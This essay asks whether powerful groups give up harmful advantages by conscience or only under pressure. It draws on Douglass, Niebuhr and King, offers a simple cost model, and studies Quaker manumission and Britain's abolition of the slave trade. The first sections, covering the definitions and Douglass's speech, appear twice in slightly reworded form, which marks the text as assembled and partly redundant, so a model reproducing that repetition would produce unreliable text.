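# Whether Powerful Groups Give Up Harmful Advantages by Choice or Only Under Pressure

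## The question and how it can be tested

Powerful groups have sometimes given up advantages that harmed other people. Slaveholders in the British West Indies lost their slaves in the 1830s, men in many countries lost their monopoly on the vote, and South Africa's white minority gave up exclusive rule in 1994. Historians and philosophers explain such changes in two competing ways. Some credit the people who suffered, whose resistance made the old arrangement too expensive or too dangerous to keep. Others credit conscience and argument, which convinced at least some of the powerful that the arrangement was wrong. The answer matters to anyone who has to live alongside a stronger party, because it bears on whether that party's good will offers any protection when nobody can force it to behave well.

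Slavery on a Jamaican sugar estate around 1800 illustrates the terms used in this argument. The planter is a *dominant actor*, meaning a person, group or system that can impose harm on others and keep the benefit. The unpaid labour is a *harmful advantage*, a benefit that its holder enjoys because others are worse off. The enslaved workers are the *affected parties*, those who bear the harm. A shopkeeper in Manchester who signs a petition against slavery is one of the *third parties*, people who neither hold the advantage nor bear the harm but can act for or against it. *Renunciation* means giving up a harmful advantage in a way that is costly to reverse. Registering a deed of freedom is renunciation, but putting the whip away for a season is not, because the planter can easily start using it again.

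The *pressure account* holds that dominant actors give up harmful advantages only when affected parties make those advantages hard to keep. The *voluntary account* holds that dominant actors sometimes give them up because of their own values, without such pressure. Because the pressure account allows no exceptions, one well-documented case of uncoerced renunciation would refute it and prove the voluntary account. That case would not show how often such renunciation happens or under what conditions, which someone deciding whether to rely on it would want to know.

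### The classic statements

In his speech *West India Emancipation*, Frederick Douglass summed up the view that powerful groups yield only under pressure: "Power concedes nothing without a demand." Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, gave the speech at Canandaigua, New York, on 3 August 1857, to mark the anniversary of emancipation in the British West Indies. He argued that people suffer as much injustice as they will put up with, and that it lessens only when they resist, "with either words or blows, or with both".

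People who quote the motto seldom mention what Douglass said about the West Indies. The British government abolished slavery there, and he thought its motive was "mainly a philanthropic one". He also gave the slaves a share of the credit because their revolts kept the planters in constant alarm and made a standing army necessary. William Wilberforce, who led the abolitionists in Parliament, was a man of peace, but he used the danger of revolt to strengthen his case. In Douglass's account, slavery ended because the abolitionists showed that it was wrong and the rebels showed that it was dangerous.

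That is much weaker than the pressure account, because a demand in this sense can be a moral argument made by an English churchgoer. Douglass was also trying to rouse his listeners, so I would not rely on the motto as a finding about history. He had just complained that many Black Americans were indifferent to their own cause, and he was answering a friend, James McCune Smith, who objected to celebrating the deeds of another race.

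## The question and how it can be tested

Powerful groups have sometimes given up advantages that harmed other people. Slaveholders in the British West Indies lost their slaves in the 1830s, men in one country after another lost their monopoly on the vote, and South Africa's white minority gave up exclusive rule in 1994. Some historians and philosophers credit the people who suffered, whose resistance made the old arrangement too expensive or too dangerous to keep. Others credit conscience and argument, which convinced at least some of the powerful that the arrangement was wrong. The answer matters to anyone who has to live alongside a stronger party, because it bears on whether they can rely on that party's good will when nobody can enforce fair treatment.

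A sugar estate in Jamaica around 1800 illustrates the terms used in the argument. The planter is a *dominant actor*, meaning a person, group or system able to impose harm on others and keep the benefit. The unpaid labour is a *harmful advantage*, a benefit that its holder enjoys because others are worse off. The enslaved workers, who bear the harm, are the *affected parties*. A shopkeeper in Manchester who signs a petition against slavery is one of the *third parties*, people who neither hold the advantage nor bear the harm but can act for or against it. *Renunciation* means giving up a harmful advantage in a way that is hard to reverse. Registering a deed of freedom is renunciation, but putting the whip away for a season is not, because the planter can easily start using it again.

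The *pressure account* is the view that dominant actors give up harmful advantages only when affected parties make keeping them costly. The *voluntary account* is the view that dominant actors sometimes do so because of their own values, without such costs. One well-documented case of a dominant actor voluntarily giving up a harmful advantage would therefore refute the pressure account and prove the voluntary one. It would not show how often this happens or under what conditions, which anyone deciding whether to rely on it would want to know.

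### The classic statements

Frederick Douglass summed up the pressure account in *West India Emancipation*: "Power concedes nothing without a demand." Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, gave the speech at Canandaigua, New York, on 3 August 1857, to mark the anniversary of emancipation in the British West Indies. He argued that people suffer as much injustice as they will put up with, and that it lessens only when they resist, "with either words or blows, or with both".

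People who quote the motto seldom mention what Douglass said about the West Indies. The British government abolished slavery there, and he thought its motive was "mainly a philanthropic one". He also gave the slaves a share of the credit, because their revolts kept the planters in constant alarm and made a standing army necessary. William Wilberforce, who led the abolitionists in Parliament, was a man of peace, yet he used the danger of revolt to strengthen his case. In Douglass's view, slavery ended because the abolitionists showed that it was wrong and the rebels showed that it was dangerous.

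That claim is much weaker than the pressure account, because a demand can be a moral argument made by an English churchgoer. The motto is also weaker evidence about history because Douglass meant it partly as a call to action. He had just complained that many Black Americans were indifferent to their own cause, and he was answering a friend, James McCune Smith, who objected to celebrating the deeds of another race.

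Reinhold Niebuhr, an American theologian, set out the theory in *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932). He thought that individuals can sometimes put another person's interest ahead of their own, but that nations, classes and races hardly ever can. In his view, a group is worse than its members at checking its impulses and understanding what outsiders need, and its members' unselfish loyalty makes the group more selfish. Privileged groups also deceive themselves into thinking that their own interest is everyone's. Niebuhr concluded that a group that exploits a weaker one gives up its position only when opposing power forces it to. He expected white Americans to refuse Black Americans equal rights until they were forced to grant them, no matter how many individual whites took up the cause.

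Martin Luther King cited Niebuhr on this point in the *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963), a reply to eight white clergymen who had called the city's civil rights protests unwise and untimely. King wrote that privileged groups "seldom" give up their privileges voluntarily, and shortly afterwards that the oppressor "never" gives freedom voluntarily. Only the first claim is compatible with the view that powerful groups sometimes give up advantages by choice. King also allowed that individuals may see the moral light and act on it. He defended nonviolent pressure through marches and sit-ins that create enough tension to make a community negotiate after it has refused to.

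Thomas Clarkson's *The History of the Rise, Progress and Accomplishment of the Abolition* gave a very different account in 1808, the year after Parliament abolished the slave trade. Clarkson had campaigned against the trade since the 1780s, and he drew a map of the campaign as a river, with each writer or campaigner as a spring or rivulet. Liberty Fund's *Thomas Clarkson and the Abolition of the Slave Trade* reprints the chapter that explains the map. Four sets of streams represent assorted English writers and clergy, English Quakers, American Quakers with their allies, and Clarkson's own circle. They meet in the committee founded in London on 22 May 1787 and swell "the torrent which swept away the Slave-trade". Clarkson found few names for the first fifty years on the map and nearly twice as many for the next fifty. For the last thirty-seven years, he found four times as many as for the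 previous hundred.

Support for a cause spreads from person to person. Someone convinces others and leaves behind books that go on persuading readers after the writer's death, and some of those readers become authors or activists themselves. Clarkson therefore predicted that opponents would find it hard to reverse the abolition permanently, because so many living advocates, and the writings of so many dead ones, could rally people to defend it.

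Clarkson, who was on the winning side, began with the success and traced back the streams that led to it. His map therefore omits ideas that came to nothing, and none of its four sets consists of enslaved people. The theory behind the map also doesn't quite explain why the powerful would give things up. In his opening chapter, Clarkson writes that when one person oppresses another, a bystander feels sympathy and wants to help the victim.

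Allen Buchanan, in *Ideology and Revolution*, takes a position between the two accounts. Like Douglass, he thinks that struggle between those at the top of a hierarchy and those who resist them is a major cause of social change. But he also thinks both sides use moral arguments, because both need allies and moral appeals help to form coalitions and hold them together. Each side adapts its arguments to the other's, and over time the contest changes morality itself. If Buchanan is right, moral persuasion can be both a weapon in the struggle and a real cause of reform, and historians should be slow to take anyone's public moral statements at face value.

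### Four grades of giving way

A choice between "voluntary" and "forced" is too coarse for cases like these. Four grades do better:

1. **Unprompted renunciation.** The dominant actor gives up the advantage though nobody has asked for it or threatened anything. An heir who freed every slave on the day of inheriting, in a district where no one had ever questioned slavery, would qualify.
2. **Renunciation after persuasion.** Somebody argues, and the dominant actor gives way although refusing would have cost little. In 1514 Bartolomé de las Casas, a Spanish priest in Cuba, gave up the forced labour of the Indians allotted to him after reading a passage of scripture on offerings taken from the poor.
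3. **A bargain struck under threat.** The dominant actor concedes something to avoid losing more. King John of England agreed to Magna Carta in June 1215, after rebel barons had taken London.
4. **Removal by force.** The dominant actor refuses and loses the advantage anyway, as the slaveholders of the American South did in the Civil War.

Unprompted renunciation is hard to separate from renunciation prompted by others. Las Casas was alone with a book when he changed his mind, but Dominican friars had been preaching against the abuse of the Indians since 1511. Unprompted renunciation may almost never happen, because somebody has nearly always raised the argument first.

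The grades matter because a person whose mind has changed has a reason to keep a promise after the danger is over, while a person who only wanted to end a threat may not. This leads to the commitment problem, in which nobody believes a promise if its maker will have no reason to keep it once the threat has passed. King John had the pope annul Magna Carta within about ten weeks of agreeing to it in June, so by the definition above he had renounced very little.

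Third parties complicate every grade except unprompted renunciation, and both "the oppressed won it" and "the powerful gave it" leave them out. They can argue, but they can also boycott, vote a government out or send an army. In the American Civil War, about 180,000 Black soldiers fought for the Union, many of them formerly enslaved, but most Union soldiers were white men, most of whom had never owned slaves. A large part of the overwhelming pressure on slaveholders therefore came from people who were neither slaveholders nor enslaved.

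When a third party is involved, we also need to specify whose choice we mean. If a parliament frees slaves over the planters' objections, the law has forced the planters to give up their advantage. The members who voted for it may have been persuaded, and may have lost nothing themselves. A historian who calls the whole event "voluntary" is treating the members' choice as if it were the planters'.

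### Why the motive is hard to establish

A little algebra shows the difficulty. Suppose that keeping an advantage is worth *b* to its holder, that the holder puts the chance of a revolt at *p*, and that a revolt would cost *L*. Let *c* be any compensation on offer, and let *m* be what the holder would pay simply to stop doing the harm. If conceding removes the danger, the holder gives way when

*pL* + *c* + *m* > *b*.

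According to the pressure account, *m* is close to zero for groups, so whether they give up a harmful advantage depends on *pL*. The voluntary account is that *m* is sometimes large enough for them to give it up without *pL*.

In a made-up example, *b* is 100, *L* is 2,000 and there is no compensation. A holder with no conscience who puts the chance of revolt at 6% expects to lose 120, and so gives way. Because no revolt has happened, the concession looks like generosity to an outsider. *A concession made before any revolt may still come from fear of one.* A second holder puts the chance at 4% and expects to lose 80, which is not enough to make this holder give way. But the second holder also values relief from guilt at 30, which brings the total to 110, and gives way too. The two cases look identical from outside. In the second, neither fear nor conscience would have been enough alone, so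 there is no answer to which of them "really" caused the concession. Douglass's description of the West Indies, with fear and a sense of moral evil acting together, has this form.

The opposite mistake is to infer that a revolt produced a reform because it came first. In *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery*, João Pedro Marques argues that historians who treat slaves as the main agents of abolition make this mistake. One of them, Nelly Schmidt, wrote that a slave rebellion preceded and precipitated every emancipation act in the French, English, Spanish, Danish and Dutch colonies. Marques replies that for most countries this is true only if "precede" can mean coming decades or even centuries earlier. Slaves also resisted in antiquity and the Middle Ages, and no abolition followed. Debate over reform can also cause revolts, and some of Douglass's contemporaries said that abolitionist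 debate in Britain had done so.

The ancient revolts are good evidence that rebellion alone does not end slavery, but poor evidence that it contributed nothing later, when it could combine with an abolitionist movement. Marques also warns that much of the testimony about slave conspiracies came from torture, and that whites probably invented some of the plots. An invented plot is no evidence of what the slaves intended, but it can still be evidence that the owners were frightened. Their fear is relevant because *p* in the inequality above stands for the holder's belief, whether or not that belief was sound.

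### Four tests

No single observation separates fear from conscience, but four kinds of evidence narrow the possibilities.

**How much did the decision-makers expect to lose?** The relevant loss is the one they expected to bear themselves, after compensation, when they made the decision. Giving up an advantage that no longer benefited them shows nothing about their values. Even a large expected loss does not settle the matter, since people also accept large losses to escape a danger they think is worse. Such a loss is evidence of conscience when keeping the advantage posed little danger to them.

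**Did the most threatened members of the dominant group move first?** If fear drove the change, a planter living among hundreds of enslaved people should have accepted emancipation sooner than an absentee owner safe in London. If argument drove it, the first to change should be those who heard the argument most, such as members of a church that preached it. But the most threatened often also have the most to lose, and may respond to danger by bringing in more soldiers instead of making concessions. The comparison therefore works best between people who had similar amounts to lose but faced different levels of danger.

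**What did decision-makers write in private?** Public speeches can overstate the role of either pressure or conscience. Wilberforce had reason to stress danger when addressing members of Parliament who were unmoved by moral arguments, and a government that has given in to a threat has reason to talk about justice, so as not to invite more threats. Diaries, cabinet papers and letters to trusted colleagues are better evidence, but they can also mislead because, as Niebuhr argued, people who profit from an arrangement are good at deceiving themselves about their motives.

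One test is to compare places where dominant groups faced different levels of threat. Pressure was not necessary where they gave up the advantage without anyone able to threaten them, and it was not sufficient where they kept the same advantage despite a severe threat. This comparison comes closest to an experiment, but its weakness is that fear can spread from one place to another. The slave revolt that began in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, in 1791 alarmed slaveholders far beyond that colony, so owners on a quiet island could still have been afraid. The clearest evidence comes from cases in which the affected people had no means of frightening anyone.

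## American Quakers give up slaveholding, 1688 to the 1780s

The Quakers, or Religious Society of Friends, are a Protestant group that began in England around 1650. Quakers in Pennsylvania and New Jersey were buying slaves by the 1680s, and most had given them up by the 1780s. No law or slave revolt forced them to, so this is probably the strongest historical candidate for a group giving up a harmful advantage by choice. But eighty-eight years passed between the first protest, in 1688, and the 1776 rule that local meetings should expel members who refused to free their slaves.

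Slavery fit poorly with Quaker beliefs. Holcomb (2016) explains in *Moral Commerce* that Friends believed every person had a divine light within. They also put unusual weight on pacifism and the Golden Rule. But their way of making decisions could slow reform. Monthly meetings handled local business and passed hard questions up to quarterly meetings, and the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting had the final say for the region. Members didn't vote but talked until they reached a "sense of the meeting", a general agreement that they took to reflect God's will, so a stubborn minority could hold up a reform for decades.

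Estimates differ on how many early Quakers owned slaves. According to Friends Journal's *Slavery in Pennsylvania*, fewer than 7% of Philadelphia families had slaves between 1682 and 1705. The historian Katharine Gerbner, in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), says that most Philadelphia Quakers owned enslaved people in 1688. These estimates are hard to reconcile, since Quakers made up much of the town. Slaveholding was certainly common among Quaker leaders. Most of the men who guided the Yearly Meeting in the 1730s were wealthy and many owned slaves, according to the historian Jean Soderlund's *Quakers and Slavery* (1985).

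### Sixty years of refusals

In 1688 four Quakers from Germantown, near Philadelphia, wrote what Mueller's *Early Protests* calls the first organised protest against slavery in the Americas. They said that the Golden Rule applied to people of every descent and colour, and that anyone who thinks stealing is wrong must also refuse to buy stolen people. Their monthly meeting sent the paper to the quarterly meeting, which found the matter too weighty and sent it on to the Yearly Meeting. The Yearly Meeting declined to judge a practice that had "so general a relation to many other parts", because Quakers elsewhere were involved in it too.

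In 1696 two respected members asked for a ban on owning and importing slaves. The Yearly Meeting advised Friends not to encourage imports, but set no penalty for those who did. Soderlund found that the Quakers of Chester, south-west of Philadelphia, asked for stronger measures in 1711, 1715 and 1716. The Yearly Meeting eventually responded by asking Friends to avoid buying newly imported slaves, but described this as "only caution and not Censure". In 1713 the Quakers' London meeting admitted that the slave trade broke the Golden Rule, but still refused to forbid members from taking part in it. Leading Quakers had thus conceded much of the moral argument some sixty years before they expelled anyone for owning slaves.

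Chester tried again in 1729. The Yearly Meeting asked the local meetings for their views, and several in New Jersey supported further restrictions on buying enslaved people. But Chesterfield Monthly Meeting objected, and its objection alone was enough to block the change (Soderlund 2023, *John Woolman's Intersecting Testimonies against Enslavement, Colonialism and the Rum Trade*).

Slaveholders also had considerable control over what Quakers could print. From 1718 a committee called the Overseers of the Press checked members' manuscripts for anything likely to cause disputes. By the 1740s at least five of the committee's seven members were slaveholders, according to *Scripture, Silence, and Institutional Power* (2026). Quakers who published without permission risked disownment, the Quaker term for expulsion.

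Benjamin Lay, who had seen plantation slavery in Barbados, published a book in 1737 that called slave-keepers apostates. At the Yearly Meeting of 1738 he threw off a plain coat to reveal military dress, stabbed a hollow book containing a bladder of red juice, and spattered the Friends sitting nearby. The meeting publicly repudiated him and his book. Soderlund thinks Lay probably encouraged later opponents of slavery, but he didn't win over the people in charge.

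### How the reformers won

John Woolman, a New Jersey Quaker, opposed slaveholding from within the Society. In 1742 his employer asked him to write a bill of sale for an enslaved woman. Woolman wrote it but privately told both his employer and the buyer that he was uneasy. He drafted an essay against slaveholding in 1746 but did not submit it to the overseers until the 1750s. By then, the appointment of six new overseers in 1752 had made the committee more receptive to antislavery writing. At about the same time, reformers took control of the Yearly Meeting, including the system of discipline that had silenced earlier antislavery Quakers.

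The Yearly Meeting of 1758 considered what to do about members who had bought slaves that summer against its advice. Some Friends wanted to soften the advice, while others proposed acting only against future buyers or waiting for God to open a way. According to Friends Journal's *Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, 1758* (1958), Woolman replied that there was no time for delay and warned that if Friends put some members' financial interests before their duty, "by terrible things in righteousness God may answer us in this matter".

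The members then recorded a "unanimous concern" against importing, buying, selling or keeping slaves for life, as quoted by Econlib (2017). But only Friends who bought or sold slaves would lose any part in leading the meeting, according to Sottile in *The Act of Manumission*. Those who kept the slaves they had would only get visits from a committee. The anniversary article in Friends Journal seems too generous in crediting Woolman's speech with ending all delay, since owners kept their slaves for up to eighteen more years. The article also leaves out the change of leadership, and Soderlund argues that the reformers succeeded only after they had weakened their aims to win wider support.

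From then on, the pressure on owners grew in stages. First, Woolman and other respected ministers visited owners at home and asked them to free their slaves. Woolman also insisted on paying his hosts' slaves for anything they did for him, which Quakers in the World's *Eliminating Slavery amongst Quakers* describes as a tactful way of embarrassing the hosts. The penalty for selling slaves removed the easiest way for an owner with an uneasy conscience to stop owning them, because an owner could no longer sell a slave and remain in good standing. Between 1757 and 1776 the meetings brought 111 disciplinary cases over slave trading, according to a count by the historian J. William Frost cited in Haverford College's *Contextual Essays*.

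In 1774 the Yearly Meeting banned buying and selling slaves outright and required owners to free those they held at the earliest opportunity. Two years later a committee reported that many members still held slaves despite the visits. In its minute of September 1776, reprinted in American Battlefield Trust's *Quakers Address the Problem of Slavery*, the Yearly Meeting told monthly meetings to try persuasion once more. If an owner still refused to sign a deed of release and further talk looked hopeless, they "should testify their disunion" with that person, meaning disown them.

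Frost concluded from the surviving deeds that few owners had freed anyone voluntarily when asked. David Satten-López, who worked on the deeds at Haverford College, similarly writes in Friends Journal's *Inside Haverford's Manumission Archives* that owners often signed more to stay in good standing with their meeting than because they had suddenly seen that slavery was wrong. The deeds alone can't establish the owners' motives, because although some include reasons such as "from a sense of duty and for my own peace", many include none, and some are fill-in-the-blank forms.

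### Who gave way first

Some owners freed people before any rule required it. Soderlund found that of the six slaveholders who died in the 1740s in Woolman's own township, Northampton, four had freed at least one person. Six is a very small sample, and these wills are weaker evidence of conscience than a deed signed in middle age, because an owner who frees someone by will keeps the benefit for life and leaves the loss to the heirs.

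Wealth seems to have made it easier to give up slaves. Sottile, in a student article on Philadelphia, reports that the share of slaveholders in the city's upper class fell from 60% to 50% between 1730 and 1750. Among craftsmen and the middle class, it rose from under 36% to over 70% in the two decades before the Seven Years' War, which began in 1756. A rich merchant could hire immigrants instead, and risked losing a leading place in the Quaker meeting if he kept trading in slaves. A craftsman had no such place to lose, and one slave could turn a small profit into a good one. The penalty for selling slaves may also have encouraged craftsmen to keep them, since freeing a slave now meant losing the whole investment. This explanation is plausible, but the 1774 wills that Sottile uses do not record religion, so it is unclear from them how many slaveholding craftsmen were Quakers.

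Quakers in Barbados, an English sugar colony, depended far more on slave labour. Over 80% of early Quakers there owned slaves, according to Friends Journal's *Christian Slavery*. George Fox, the founder of Quakerism, had made the moral argument to them and told them to free their slaves after a term of years. Yet fewer than 10% of the island's Quaker slaveholders arranged in their wills to free anyone, according to Christian History Institute's *Seeking freedom*. Few Quakers gave up their slaves where doing so would have meant giving up a plantation. The comparison with Philadelphia is not quite fair, however, because Quakers there were also ignoring such advice in the late seventeenth century.

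### Fear, war and the price of labour

Fear of rebellion was probably not the main reason Philadelphia Quakers gave up slaveholding. The Germantown protesters mentioned the risk, as did Robert Pyle, another early critic, in 1698. But enslaved people made up only 6.3% of the population of Woolman's county in 1745, far too few to threaten a takeover. Where Quakers did fear revolt, some became stricter. In her work on the early Caribbean, the historian Kristen Block found that some joined unarmed patrols that reported suspected plots. If fear were the main cause, Quakers in Barbados should have moved first, because the enslaved population there was much larger in proportion to the white population.

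Enslaved people could still make slavery costly without a revolt. Cadwalader Morgan, one of the two members who petitioned in 1696, had considered buying a slave but worried that the man might run away or misbehave and bring "more Loss and Trouble" than profit. He also came to believe that God did not permit the purchase. In *Freedom by Degrees*, Nash and Soderlund partly credit escapes and other resistance with ending slavery in Pennsylvania, alongside ideology and masters' ability to afford to do without slaves. Their explanation covers owners of every religion, not only Quakers.

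War had a clearer influence on the Quakers in particular. Fighting on the Pennsylvania frontier led them to give up control of the colonial government in 1756, and many took the bloodshed as a sign that they had become worldly. They were therefore likely to take Woolman's warning about "terrible things" seriously. The warning was a kind of threat, though not one made by slaves. The fear it raised depended on a moral belief, because an owner would hardly expect God to punish slaveholding unless he suspected it was a sin.

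The war also made slaves more useful, at least for a time. The army was enlisting indentured servants, who worked for a fixed number of years to pay for their passage, and the Philadelphia merchant Thomas Willing concluded that "we must make more general use of slaves". Quakers therefore made their 1758 decision when labour was scarce, which counts against the idea that they were giving up slaveholding because they no longer needed it.

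That idea fits the 1770s better. The number of slaves in Philadelphia fell from 1,682 in 1770 to 1,394 in 1775, or from 10.7% of the population to 7.5%, according to figures that Sottile reproduces. Quaker owners were freeing people in those years, so the campaign may have caused part of the fall. Opinion outside the Society was shifting too. The Continental Congress agreed in 1774 to stop slave imports, and Philadelphia had an antislavery society by 1775, as AM Digital notes. But Pennsylvania passed no abolition law until 1780, and that law freed only children born after it, following long terms of service. An owner who cared only about money would therefore have done better to wait for the law than to free people sooner.

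### Whose choice it was

The Quaker case counts against the pressure account, because the people who made slaveholding difficult for owners were mostly fellow Quakers, not the slaves. It is much weaker evidence that owners gave up slaves because of their own values. A few, such as the Northampton testators, seem to have been persuaded, but many others held out through years of visits and gave in only when they faced expulsion. Those who pressed them had often given up less for their principles. Woolman's father, for example, hated slavery but apparently never owned a slave.

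Still, expulsion was a mild penalty. It took away no property, so it worked on owners who valued their standing among other Quakers but would have done little to anyone else. Some owners left the Society and kept their slaves. A society that expels slaveholders will eventually have none, even if they free nobody, so the end of slaveholding among Quakers doesn't show how many people were freed. Avis Wanda McClinton, in Friends Journal's *Inside the 339 Manumissions and Beyond Project*, writes that many owners sold their slaves as opinion turned against slavery. She gives no figure, but each such sale ended a Quaker's slaveholding without freeing anyone.

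### What the freed people received

Haverford's collection documents the freeing of 339 people between 1765 and 1790, often after a delay. An owner could satisfy the meeting by promising to free a five-year-old at 18 or 21, and keep the child's labour until then. In May 1777, Mary Newbold signed a deed that would free a boy named Sip in 1792. Freedom was also precarious. Kidnappers seized free Black people and sold them, and many of those released had to sign on for years as indentured servants to get food and shelter. New Jersey's slave code, in force until the Revolution, barred freed people from owning land and required a £200 bond for each person released, compared with £30 in Pennsylvania.

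A few owners also gave property or money to the people they freed. Woolman's grandfather, Henry Burr, left a woman named Maria her freedom in 1742, along with furniture, a cow and some chickens. In 1767 Woolman's brother Abner freed two people his wife had inherited and decided to pay them for what their work had added to the estate. The historian Gary Nash recounts in Bunk's *The Tireless Abolitionist Nobody Ever Heard of* that Warner Mifflin, a Delaware Quaker, gave the men he freed cash, land or a share of the crop as restitution. The rule of 1776 threatened owners who would not sign a deed, but those who also paid went beyond it, so their payments are better evidence of conscience than the deeds are. It is unknown how many freed people received anything, and McClinton's project is still investigating whether owners kept their promises of later freedom.

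## Britain's abolition and suppression of the slave trade, 1807 to 1867

A Quaker meeting could discipline only Quakers, so campaigners needed an Act of Parliament to end the British slave trade, because an Act would also bind people who saw nothing wrong with slavery. They got one in 1807, and for the next sixty years British governments tried to make other countries stop too. The trade was still profitable, and the Africans it harmed had little power over Parliament, so this looks like a promising case of a powerful group giving up a harmful advantage by choice.

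### What Britain gave up

Britain had more to lose than any other country. According to Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), British ships carried 52% of the slaves who crossed the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–1806. Both shares were rising. The sugar alone was worth about 4% of Britain's national income.

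Kaufmann and Pape chose the case because they knew of no more expensive example of what they call costly international moral action. Such a policy must have an explicit moral justification and must leave the country's citizens worse off on balance, in wealth, lives or security. Many or most citizens must recognise that they lose something by it. Most of the important political groups, and especially the policy's strongest supporters, must also bear part of the loss. Otherwise a small group could do good entirely at other people's expense, which Kaufmann and Pape would call a hijacking of the state.

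Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimate that Britain's campaign against the slave trade cost it roughly 1.8% of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867. By comparison, Norway, the most generous donor of development aid, gave an average of 1% of its national income a year between 1975 and 1996. About 5,000 Britons also died in the campaign, mainly from disease, with the heaviest losses in the naval squadron that patrolled off West Africa.

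Most of the 1.8% is trade Britain lost rather than government spending. The figure therefore depends on how much business British slavers, exporters and shippers would otherwise have done, which nobody can know exactly. It also includes the compensation slaveholders received in the 1830s, so it is too high an estimate of the cost of ending the slave trade alone.

In the thirty-five years after Britain abolished the slave trade in 1807, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly 25%, while production in competing slave economies rose by more than 210%. By 1850 Britain's share of the world's sugar had fallen to 15%. Emancipation also came during this period, so the 1807 ban was not the only cause.

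Many people expected these losses, which makes them better evidence of conscience than unexpected losses would be. In Sheffield, 769 cutlers petitioned against the slave trade in 1789 even though they expected to lose exports to Africa. In 1806 Liverpool, the centre of the trade, replaced its long-serving MP Banastre Tarleton, a famous defender of the West Indian planters, with a supporter of abolition. Opponents of each new measure also told the public what it would cost.

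### From disapproval to action

Many Britons disapproved of slavery long before they did anything about it. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about his history book *Moral Capital*, Christopher Leslie Brown argues that historians have been too quick to assume that moral beliefs explain actions. People in the eighteenth century who learned about the slave trade were often horrified and then carried on as before. Brown thinks this is the normal response, and that people only occasionally organise around their moral beliefs.

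Historians disagree about how common disapproval of the slave trade was. Morgan writes in *Ending the Slave Trade* (2010) that most Europeans before the late eighteenth century saw little moral difference between shipping Africans and any other cargo. In 1783 an English court heard an insurance claim over the *Zong*, a slave ship whose sailors had thrown 133 Africans overboard, and the Lord Chief Justice compared their loss to the loss of horses. The Commons dismissed a Quaker petition against the trade that same year.

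Brown thinks the American Revolution helped turn disapproval of slavery into a political movement. American patriots blamed British merchants for slavery, and the British blamed American planters. Neither side did much about slavery at first, but the quarrel broke what Brown calls a "conspiracy of silence" that had suited everyone except the enslaved. Most abolitionists also had another purpose that mattered to them at least as much. Thomas Clarkson, for example, was in his early twenties when the movement began and hoped to make his name through it. Brown doesn't think this ambition made him insincere.

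Kaufmann and Pape argue that the most important of these other purposes was religious reform at home. The campaign's core supporters were Protestant Dissenters such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists, whom the law barred from the universities and many public offices. They saw the planters, the aristocracy and the established Church as parts of one corrupt system. Many also believed that God punished nations for their sins, and they took the loss of the American colonies as a sign of his anger. In 1807 the abolitionist James Stephen told readers to "look to Africa and to the West Indies" for the reason England was suffering.

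Kaufmann and Pape conclude that Dissenters accepted great sacrifices mainly to save England, and that concern for foreigners would probably not have been enough. But the two motives are hard to separate, because the Dissenters, like the Philadelphia Quakers, feared divine punishment for slavery only because they believed it was wrong.

### Why Parliament gave way

About thirty members of the House of Commons, nicknamed the Saints, opposed the slave trade out of religious conviction. The planters and merchants of the West India interest could count on roughly the same number. The result therefore depended on members with no strong commitment either way.

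Most of the campaign's support was outside Parliament. In 1788 local committees sent in 102 petitions, probably with more than 60,000 signatures. In 1791–92 they sent 519, with about 390,000 signatures, equal to nearly a fifth of the country's adult men. The Commons voted in 1792 to end the trade gradually, but the House of Lords did not agree. The French Revolution then made reform look dangerous, and abolition bills failed repeatedly between 1795 and 1805.

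Kaufmann and Pape call the deal that eventually passed abolition a "saintly logroll". In ordinary logrolling, politicians trade votes on each other's favourite bills. The Saints agreed on little except slavery, so they had no votes to trade, but a party that helped them could improve its standing with a public that mostly could not vote. Abolition was also an easier concession for conservatives than wider voting rights, because most of its effects would fall overseas. The conservative leader William Pitt had warned in 1795 that blocking every reform risked building up revolutionary frustration.

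In 1806 Lord Grenville formed a coalition with the more reform-minded Whigs, and for the first time the government was determined to pass abolition. Abolition also now looked patriotic instead of revolutionary, because the navy had beaten the French and Spanish at Trafalgar and Napoleon had brought back slavery in the French colonies. After 1832 the campaigners could offer votes as well. Dissenters then made up an estimated 21% of the electorate, more than the gap between the two main parties at any election from 1835 to 1857.

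Politicians were therefore under pressure, but mostly from British petitioners and voters. The influence of enslaved people on the 1807 decision is harder to establish. Morgan notes that the movement took hold in the 1780s, during a period of about twelve years without a slave rebellion in the British West Indies, and that the revolution in Haiti hindered the abolitionists for a decade before it helped them.

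### Did abolition serve Britain's economic interest?

The Trinidadian historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that abolition had mainly economic causes. In his account, profits from the slave trade helped pay for early British industry, which then outgrew the sugar colonies. As colonial sugar became less profitable and needed more support, manufacturers turned against the monopolies that protected it. If Williams was right, Britain gave up something it no longer needed, and abolition is weak evidence about anyone's values.

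Drescher (1977), in *Econocide*, replied that British slavery was at the height of its potential in 1807. On this view, public mobilisation made the government act against the country's economic interest, and the book's title refers to that self-inflicted harm. Morgan agrees that the decline came after abolition. The British slave system had troubles in the 1780s, but it grew over the whole period from 1783 to 1807, both in absolute terms and compared with its rivals.

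Most historians have sided with Drescher on this point. Kaufmann and Pape call the idea of an earlier decline discredited. After a decade of debate, a reviewer in The New York Review of Books judged that *Econocide* had "undercut a vital part of the Williams thesis", but thought Drescher should have distinguished more clearly between the colonies' profits and their structural weaknesses. David Beck Ryden has since tried to revive the argument for decline, and Morgan considers his attempt the best so far.

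Williams's claim about the origins of British industry has held up better. Figueroa and Fouka (2023), in *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, cite recent work by Heblich, Redding and Voth, who found that slaveholding wealth helped move parts of Britain from farming to industry. Figueroa and Fouka also point out that slavery could grow while its share of the economy shrank. A manufacturer might then have little reason to defend it, even though planters were doing well.

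Some slaveholders also had reasons to accept a ban. On older islands such as Barbados, planters increasingly believed that births could replace imports. In 1801 a Barbadian estate manager said he would as soon advise throwing money into the sea as buying Africans. A ban would also raise the price of the slaves these planters already owned and hold back newer colonies such as Demerara, which needed more labour.

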